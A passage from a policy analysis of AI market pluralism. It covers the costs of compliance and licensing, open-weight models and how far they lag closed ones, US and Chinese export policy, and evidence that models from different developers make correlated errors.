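These compute thresholds imply very different budgets. Suppose an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Reaching the EU's upper threshold would cost about $14 million, and reaching its lower one only $140,000. A developer that crosses the American threshold can almost certainly afford a safety team, but the EU's lower threshold may cover a university spin-off that doesn't have a lawyer.

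### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone must comply | Cost if only developers above $500 million must comply |
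|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0 |
| $400 million | 5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The exemption helps the two smallest companies most, but the company with $600 million still pays more than sixteen times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does.

Official estimates for the EU's rules are much lower than $20 million. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. These estimates cover high-risk AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model. But even costs thirty times higher would be less than a tenth of the cost of training a model past the American threshold.

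Such a cost is more likely to drive out a developer if the weakest one is already close to giving up. In the earlier free-entry example, with a market size of 100 and a fixed cost of 400, four firms just broke even. If compliance adds 20 to the fixed cost, only three can survive. But if the fixed cost had been 300, all four could have paid the extra 20. At the frontier, paperwork alone seems unlikely to drive out a developer, and having a release delayed or refused would do far more damage.

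### Growing past the threshold

A threshold can also discourage companies from growing. A developer with a 20% profit margin earns $100 million on sales of $500 million. If exceeding $500 million in sales adds $20 million a year in costs, the developer needs $600 million in sales to earn $100 million again. It might prefer to stay just below the threshold, raise its prices instead of adding customers, or train a slightly smaller model.

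There is good evidence that ordinary companies stay small to avoid regulation. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that an unusually large number stayed just under the threshold. They used a model of how firms grow to estimate that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. A successful AI developer can multiply its revenue in a year and may hardly notice such a threshold, so the effect would probably be strongest on slower-growing companies behind the frontier.

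The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by imposing duties in steps, so a developer does not face them all at once. The July text also combines the revenue and spending of companies under common control, which stops a large company from hiding a project in a small subsidiary. A start-up could therefore face the heavier rules as soon as a large technology company took control of it, which gives it a small reason to stay independent.

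Revenue is still an imperfect sign of danger. *Congress moves at tech pace* cites Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $32 billion that had published little beyond a short website. An earlier draft would have exempted any company with less than $50 million in revenue, however large its models. FRONTIER's basic duties apply to all developers above the compute threshold. But a company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory could spend $10 billion on AI, sell nothing, and avoid the audit.

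The July text lets the government raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers if training budgets keep rising. It also means the law would not cover dangerous models once they became cheap enough to train. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, a model that needs 8 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁶, the threshold, in two years.

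### What happened in other industries

Medical devices offer a useful comparison because companies need approval or clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell many of them. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* studied what happened after the FDA moved some types of device into a less strict category. It compared the changes in new technologies, firm entry, prices and injuries with those for types of device whose rules stayed the same. More firms entered after the rules became looser, and innovation grew most among small and inexperienced companies.

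After the FDA deregulated some medical devices, deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably increase, and some fell. Rogers suggests that companies took more care because looser rules exposed them to more lawsuits. This supports the case for liability instead of licensing, with two reservations. First, the FDA chose which devices to deregulate, and presumably avoided those it thought most dangerous. Second, a patient injured by an implant can find the manufacturer and sue, but an AI disaster might cause more damage than any company could pay for.

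A study of American cement plants suggests that stricter rules can benefit existing firms. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) examined the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which tightened rules on emissions and permits. Ryan estimated firms' costs from their decisions to enter, leave or expand, then used a model of competition to work out how the amendments changed the market. The amendments significantly raised the cost of entry, and the loss of competition reduced the industry's total benefit to producers and consumers by between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Existing firms gained overall because fewer new plants competed with them, although a simpler calculation would have shown them losing.

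Given the two studies, a strict licence is fairly likely to reduce entry. They are weaker evidence about how many frontier developers would remain, because makers of cement and heart valves do not have to spend $1 billion on a new model every few months.

### Do the leading companies want licensing?

Existing companies can therefore benefit from rules that also cost them money. This is the basis of the argument about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that concentration in foundation models could increase regulatory capture, and that leading companies might lobby to keep rivals out.

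The companies' own requests offer some evidence for this suspicion. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the fact that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". OpenAI has since proposed a federal framework that includes severe-risk tests, outside audits and safety conditions for selling to the government. It already has a large safety staff, so it could meet such requirements more easily than a newcomer.

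But the companies' positions vary too much to fit a simple plan to exclude rivals. Altman also said that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 a year later. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Congress to require developers to publish their testing methods and plans for reducing risk. Disclosure rules like these, with exemptions for small companies, would do little to keep start-ups out.

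Lobbying over state laws is just as hard to interpret. Many companies want one federal law to replace the states' rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, objects that one such bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The leading developers would benefit if the federal rules were weak, but a small developer would also spend less complying with one set of rules than with fifty.

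Groups that fear AI companies' influence often want stricter rules. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for binding standards written by the government instead of by the companies. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting and suggests that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could screen out unsafe models.

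Screening developers through licensing could be valuable because an additional developer may be a hazard. Suppose that four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a fifth, careless one has a 20% chance. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 35%. Refusing the careless developer a licence reduces this to 18.5%. But if the regulator wrongly refuses one of the careful four and licenses the careless one, the risk falls only to about 31%, and the public loses a careful provider.

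No current test can make that distinction reliably. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposed framework because its most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist.

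A regulator without good tests would have to judge applicants by what it can see, such as their paperwork, staff and past record. Leading developers do well on all of these, so an early licensing system could favour them even if its officials were honest. For now, compulsory incident reports and audits, along with a power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency, seem safer for pluralism. The case for licensing would be stronger if evaluators learned to identify unsafe developers before their models caused harm.

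### Paying for training data

Developers may also need licences from the owners of the books, articles and databases in their training data. The law is unsettled, as The Rio Times explains in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Two California judges found in 2025 that training on books could be fair use, which needs no permission. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies of books, rather than over training on them, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. That was only 5% of what Anthropic had raised that February, but it would have bankrupted most start-ups.

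On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court held that this was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle the question for foundation models. ROSS had closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A lawsuit by an established company can use up a small rival's money years before a court decides the case.

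Requiring developers to pay for all their data would mainly benefit copyright owners and companies with plenty of cash or large data collections of their own, like Google and Meta. The CLEAR Act, a Senate bill that the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in February, would require developers, before releasing a model, to file a summary of the copyrighted works they used. Filing might be cheap, but the summary would show copyright owners whom to sue. Licences priced as a percentage of revenue would be easier on newcomers than large upfront payments, because a developer with few customers would pay little.

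## Do open-weight releases create independent providers?

An open-weight release seems to remove most of the cost of entry. A company that could never afford to train a frontier model can download one and sell access to it within days. If every such company counted as an independent provider, there would already be many.

### Supplying a model and developing one

Anyone with a model's weights can host it on their own or rented chips, train it further, and inspect its internal calculations. Hosting by other companies helps when a developer cannot meet demand. In July 2026, Moonshot AI received so many requests within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3 that it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, according to 央视网's *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), a report by Chinese state television. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and other companies could then serve the customers it had turned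 away.

Hosting a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is expensive. At half a byte per parameter, just loading it takes 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 H100 chips, which cost about $315,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. Smaller models are cheaper to run but weaker. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below.

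Large companies can afford this, and some have switched. The British finance company Revolut replaced coding assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic with Zhipu's GLM for about 2,000 engineers. A Revolut manager said coding now takes about 60% less time and the cost of using models has fallen by nearly 90%, according to *综述｜中国开源模型在全球产业端加速落地* (荀, 杨 and 康, 2026), an article for China's state news agency. Other companies struggle to put open models into production. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers complained more about computing costs (27%) and complex deployment (23%) than about poor performance (17%).

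Adapting a model is much more common than building one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen alone.

An open-weight release usually leaves out things an outsider would need to build the next model, including the training data. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names exceptions such as Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, but these are mostly research models. Even with the full data and methods, a newcomer would need enough computing power to use them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier and weaker model than K3. At the chip speed and rental price used in the earlier licensing example, that final training run would cost about $8 million, not counting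 experiments.

Hosting an open-weight model can make a company an independent supplier, but not an independent developer. A company that hosts Moonshot's Kimi K3 could keep offering it if Moonshot shut down, decide for itself which requests to refuse, or retrain the model to be more cautious, but it could not make K4. Even if a hundred companies hosted Kimi, the model would still come from one developer, and a fault in the weights would reach all of their customers.

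A company that hosts an open-weight model may still depend on its developer, because the weights come with a licence. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone sell access to its models. Lambert points out that the licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require companies that sell access to get a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. Hosts above that threshold are the most able to replace Moonshot or Meta in an emergency, so the condition weakens the most useful backups. Courts have not tested many of these terms.

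### How far behind are open models?

The quality of a host's service is limited by the open-weight models it can download. Estimates of how far these models lag behind closed ones range from three to ten months.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also gives lags for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute for cyber capabilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a commercially available closed model first matched the best open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

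A further analysis in 2026 used 17 tests to measure how long it took an open model to reach a given score after a closed model first did.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber capability (UK AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
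| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Tests with public questions (17-test analysis) | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with private questions (17-test analysis) | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. A developer can train on the published questions or very similar ones, sometimes unintentionally. Results that Amazon (2026) published with its open model, Ergo, fit this explanation. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (71.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6, while Opus scored 85.3, Astra 80.8 and Ergo 65.4. Amazon's choice of tasks may favour Ergo, but it hardly explains why Kimi went from leading the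 closed models to trailing them by more than 20 points.

Private tests, by contrast, can understate how capable Chinese models are. Testers often run these models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers a model's scores. The true general lag is perhaps around six months, though nobody has measured it well enough to be sure.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. By Raschka's measure, the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If all open developers stopped publishing now, the providers hosting their models would be about fifteen months behind by next December.

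All these estimates leave out models that closed developers have built but not released. The lag behind the best model in existence is longer:

true lag = measured lag + time the closed developer kept its model private

For example, if Anthropic had a model as good as K3.1 Pro two months before it sold one, K3.1 Pro was really about four months behind when it came out. Raschka notes that private models may have reached these scores earlier. The gap may be even wider for restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but a company that depends on published weights can't use them.

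A lag of several months matters most if a defender needs a model as capable as the attacker's, or if a rival's model is needed to keep one company from gaining exclusive power. Open models are a weaker substitute for those purposes than their market share suggests.

### Who publishes the models, and why

In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Mozilla found that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. The best open models therefore depend heavily on the plans of a few companies in one country.

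Companies release open-weight models for different reasons. Fu Qiang of Moonshot told Chinese state television that the company wanted to show how its technology had progressed and to help the whole open-source industry develop. Lambert mentions a commercial reason, which is to give away a complement, something customers need alongside the product the company sells. Alibaba publishes Qwen models but charges for running them on its cloud. Amazon rents out chips, so it gains if Ergo brings more work to its data centres.

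A company can stop releasing model weights when its interests change. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but not those of Muse Spark when it launched in April 2026. It later released Muse Spark Open, but kept its stronger October model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and several later models only through its API before releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 but kept its flagship models closed.

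A developer has less power over customers once its model's weights are public. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Customers who disliked the new price could move to another company hosting the same weights. They would not have that option with DeepSeek's next model if the company kept its weights private.

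American companies have begun to offer more alternatives. Google released Gemma 4 in April, Meta followed with Muse Spark Open, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had asked Amazon for an open-weight model from an American provider. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

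Amazon's open-weight model Ergo would be a useful backup if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, but its users might still depend on Amazon. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easy it will be at first to run the 1.1-trillion-parameter model elsewhere, since Amazon optimised it for its own chips. But Ergo works with the most popular software for hosting open models, so other companies may solve this problem fairly soon.

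### Washington and Beijing

Governments can interrupt this supply. The United States could stop its companies from using Chinese models, and China could stop its developers from publishing them.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says that after Kimi K3 came out, American officials discussed limits on government purchases, security warnings and pressure from regulators. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have effectively blocked American access to their technology without a licence. A coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations replied in a public letter on 24 July 2026 that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier.

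The administration did not ban Chinese open-weight models. As of mid-October, it had not put their developers on the Entity List either, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower approach that combines purchasing restrictions, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

In November, officials were considering a rule that would make companies say on their websites if they used Chinese AI. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would damage pluralism much less than a ban, because companies could still keep a Chinese model as a backup. A ban could not erase the copies they already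 had, but it would probably leave American hosts without new versions of the strongest open models.

China's plans could have a larger effect on future releases. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the restrictions would cover the core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
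- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so the existing open versions of all three could keep circulating.

Their successors would not have that exemption until they were public too. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, approved almost as soon as a company files, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October.

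The draft treats open models favorably, but it would create a procedure that Beijing could later tighten, and there is some reason to think it might. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July, Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If Beijing imposed such limits, a foreign company that had already downloaded K3 could keep using it but would need a new source for anything better.

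### Should governments require openness?

If voluntary releases are unreliable, a government could require developers to be more open. Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this could backfire.

Their economic model has two periods. In the first, an established developer chooses its fee and how much it will share to help others adapt its foundation model. A software company then decides how much effort to put into adapting that model for its customers, and the experience makes the same model easier to adapt later. In the second period, a rival developer appears, and the software company can switch. Openness encourages the software company to use the established developer's model, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

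The developer's best strategy depends on how much the software company learns from experience:

| Value of experience with the model | Fee | Openness | What the developer is trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Full | Earn money now and let the customer leave |
| Medium | High | Restricted | Make leaving harder |
| High | Low | Partial, but greater than in the row above | Build up the customer's experience so that it stays |

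A full-openness rule can disrupt the low-fee strategy, in which the developer charges little because it expects to keep the customer. If the rule makes switching so attractive that the customer will leave anyway, the developer has no reason to keep its fee low.

For illustration, suppose the software company's effort equals (10 − fee) ÷ cost of adaptation. With a fee of 2 and a cost of 2, its effort is 4. If the rule lowers the cost to 1.5 but the developer raises its fee to 5, effort falls to about 3.3, even though the model is more open.

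Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the loss in the first period exceeds the gain from easier switching in the second. The trap can disappear if the software company can apply its experience to the rival's model. That seems plausible for a company that calls models through standard software, but less so for one that has spent a year tuning its product to one model's behavior.

The result also assumes that the developer can still charge for a fully open model. That assumption is realistic for required documentation, or for a licence with a revenue threshold like Kimi K3's. It fits poorly with DeepSeek's licence, which lets any host offer the same weights without paying DeepSeek. The greater danger of forcing developers to publish weights on DeepSeek's terms is that they might not earn enough to train the next model. Rules that make switching easier, such as common software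 interfaces, look safer for pluralism than a general duty to publish.

### Research and continuity

Open weights let outside researchers trace the internal calculations behind a model's answers, alter them and see what changes, whereas an API gives them only the answers. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, while a closed developer may have withdrawn or updated its model by then. Lambert, who builds open models, argues that this kind of access helps both safety and long-term innovation. The research is most useful when its findings carry over to newer closed models, but outsiders often cannot check whether they do.

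Continuity of supply is a more immediate benefit. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide, including Americans, whom the order did not target. A company running an open-weight model on its own servers could have kept working.

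### Safeguards and recall

The same permanence is dangerous when the model can do serious harm. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use, ban accounts and withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy that someone else controls. Semafor notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards, which could give criminals easier access to its cyber and biological capabilities. Criminals would have no reason to install a safer version if the developer published one.

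In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM 5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. A closed model might do the same work, but its developer would have a chance to notice.

Open releases also limit how long a careful closed developer's safeguards can help. If Epoch's cyber lag of six to seven months holds, a developer that restricts a dangerous new model gives defenders about half a year to repair their systems before anyone can download an equivalent. The delay helps only if software companies and their customers install the repairs in that time.

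Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk" and has suggested that all powerful models should undergo safety tests. Anthropic competes with open developers, so it has a commercial interest in this debate. Still, testing before release is more important for open models, because developers cannot recall the weights once they have released them.

A hospital or bank that wants a backup can usually manage with open weights that are six months old, and researchers can learn a lot from them too. Developers could therefore wait to publish a model until defenders have had time to prepare for its capabilities, and withhold any model that would help someone make a biological weapon. This would preserve most of the continuity and research benefits of open release, but it would do little to stop the owner of a much stronger closed model from misusing it.

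## Do models from different companies fail in different ways?

Companies that host the same open weights share every fault in them. Models trained by separate developers may also share faults, because separately developed software has turned out to do so, contrary to what engineers once assumed.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will hardly ever be wrong. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and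 Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Having the programs written at two universities did not help, because the shared faults appeared at both. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but does not work with a computer's limited precision.

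About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because testing catches unusual mistakes and leaves the ones that many people make. If this also applies to AI, each developer's safety tests may remove the faults found only in its own model and leave those it shares with other developers' models.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper had said only that the method was less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

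*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

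Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting could override one very bad program, but not a mistake that most of the group made.

### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works properly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a mathematical model of two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each can rank the applicants with either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

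Suppose that only one of many applicants is outstanding. A recruiter puts her at the top of the list 60% of the time and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. A list that misses her puts her near the bottom. If both firms use their own recruiters, the chance that one of them hires her is:

1 − 0.4² = 84%

If both firms use the algorithm, they work down the same list, and the chance that one of them hires her is only 80%. Each firm's chance of hiring her falls from 42% to 40%. But neither firm wants to give up the algorithm alone, because its chance would drop to 36% while its rival kept the better tool.

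Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen with any ranking method that meets two conditions. First, when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best applicant, each list's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that chooses after another firm must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate list.

The same problem could affect two security companies that search for software flaws with the same model, because they would tend to find the same flaws. The loss may be small, as it is in the example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

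### What a shared cause does to the odds

For safety, the more serious problem is that a shared fault can defeat every backup at once. Suppose that three models each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that 30% of each model's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same gap in their training data. That cause makes all three fail 3% of the time. In the other 97% of cases, each model must fail about 7.2% of the time to keep its total at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then:

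0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³ ≈ 3.04%

| | Independent failures | 30% of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model fails | 27.1% | 22.5% | 10% |
| At least two fail, so a majority vote is wrong | 2.8% | 4.4% | 10% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 3.0% | 10% |

The shared cause makes a redundancy risk, where harm occurs only if every developer fails, thirty times as likely. It reduces a weakest-link risk, where one failure is enough, from 27.1% to 22.5%. The average number of failures is the same in every column, but correlation concentrates them in fewer occasions. The lower weakest-link risk is a benefit only if three simultaneous failures do not cause much more harm than one.

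Adding more developers would barely reduce the chance of joint failure. Ten independent models would all fail together in one case in ten billion, but ten models with the shared cause would still all fail together in 3% of cases. In this example, three or more developers protect against joint failure about as well as 1.5 independent ones would. A concentration index would still count ten equal companies as ten, because it measures only market shares and doesn't account for how the models fail.

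The 30% figure is an assumption. Researchers have measured how often real models make the same mistakes, but mostly on exam questions and programming problems.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measures how often both models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

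| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer slightly more often if they came from the same company, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. Kim and colleagues' estimates for HELM imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer in about 74% of the cases where both were wrong. A Google model and one from the software company Writer did so in 99.9% of such cases, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

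Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each employer picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with only 0.3% if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so only part of the overlap in rejections is error.

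Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the problem that accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. A standard measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

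If the two models in fact match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and include each model's confidence. They found that the mistakes of popular frontier models became more similar as the models became more capable.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to grade other models' written answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model got 51%. This bias is a problem for companies that want to use one model to check another's work, and choosing a judge from a different developer doesn't solve it if the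 two models resemble each other.

### Five models voting

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of shared errors more directly. The researchers had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, ran the rest on a larger set of tests, and calculated how often a majority of three or five programs would be right.

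Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached roughly 95%. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Using different models therefore helped much more than asking one model five times, while changing the programming language or the instructions made little difference.

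Some combinations did better than others, such as groups of five drawn from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which achieved 69% of the possible gain. But the best single model, gpt-oss, was 98% reliable alone, while the most reliable pair reached 97%. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest the program had to accept, where a backup would be most useful.

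Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less correlated failures, contrary to the two studies of exam questions. The stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the similarity among the strongest models, because a mistake in the answer key would make every good model appear wrong in the same way. It is still unclear how correlated failures are among current frontier models, because Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models and the models in both 2025 studies are now old.

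### Where shared faults come from

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists several things that AI systems from separate suppliers can share, four of which matter most here.

| What the systems share | Likely effect | Does changing company help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same gaps, and the same exposure to data that someone has poisoned | Usually not much |
| A base model, or a teacher used for distillation | Very similar errors, and attacks that work on both | Only if the new model has a different origin |
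| Training methods and safety tests | Similar habits of refusing or approving requests | Often |
| Agent software and tools | The same configuration faults | Only if the software changes too |

Developers all train their models on large parts of the public internet. Tihanyi and colleagues, whom Ghanem cites, analysed about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Public code contains many such flaws, so we would expect models that learned from it to make similar errors.

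*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically why training more models on the same data may not help. If a rare kind of case makes up a fraction p of all cases, the chance that a random sample of N examples contains none is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a case that occurs once in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time and a sample of 5,000 misses it 0.7% of the time. When the case is missing, every model trained on that sample can get it wrong. Training more models on the same data helps only with mistakes caused by chance in training.

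Models are more closely related when one is distilled from another or built on its open weights. All the variants of Qwen, for example, descend from one company's models. A customer who replaces an American model with one distilled from it may gain less diversity than they would expect from switching companies. Even unrelated models can go offline together if their developers rent from the same cloud company.

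Copying a rival's safety method reduces weakest-link risks, but developers that all rely on the same method will share any flaw in it. For redundancy risks, it would be safer if developers kept some methods of their own too.

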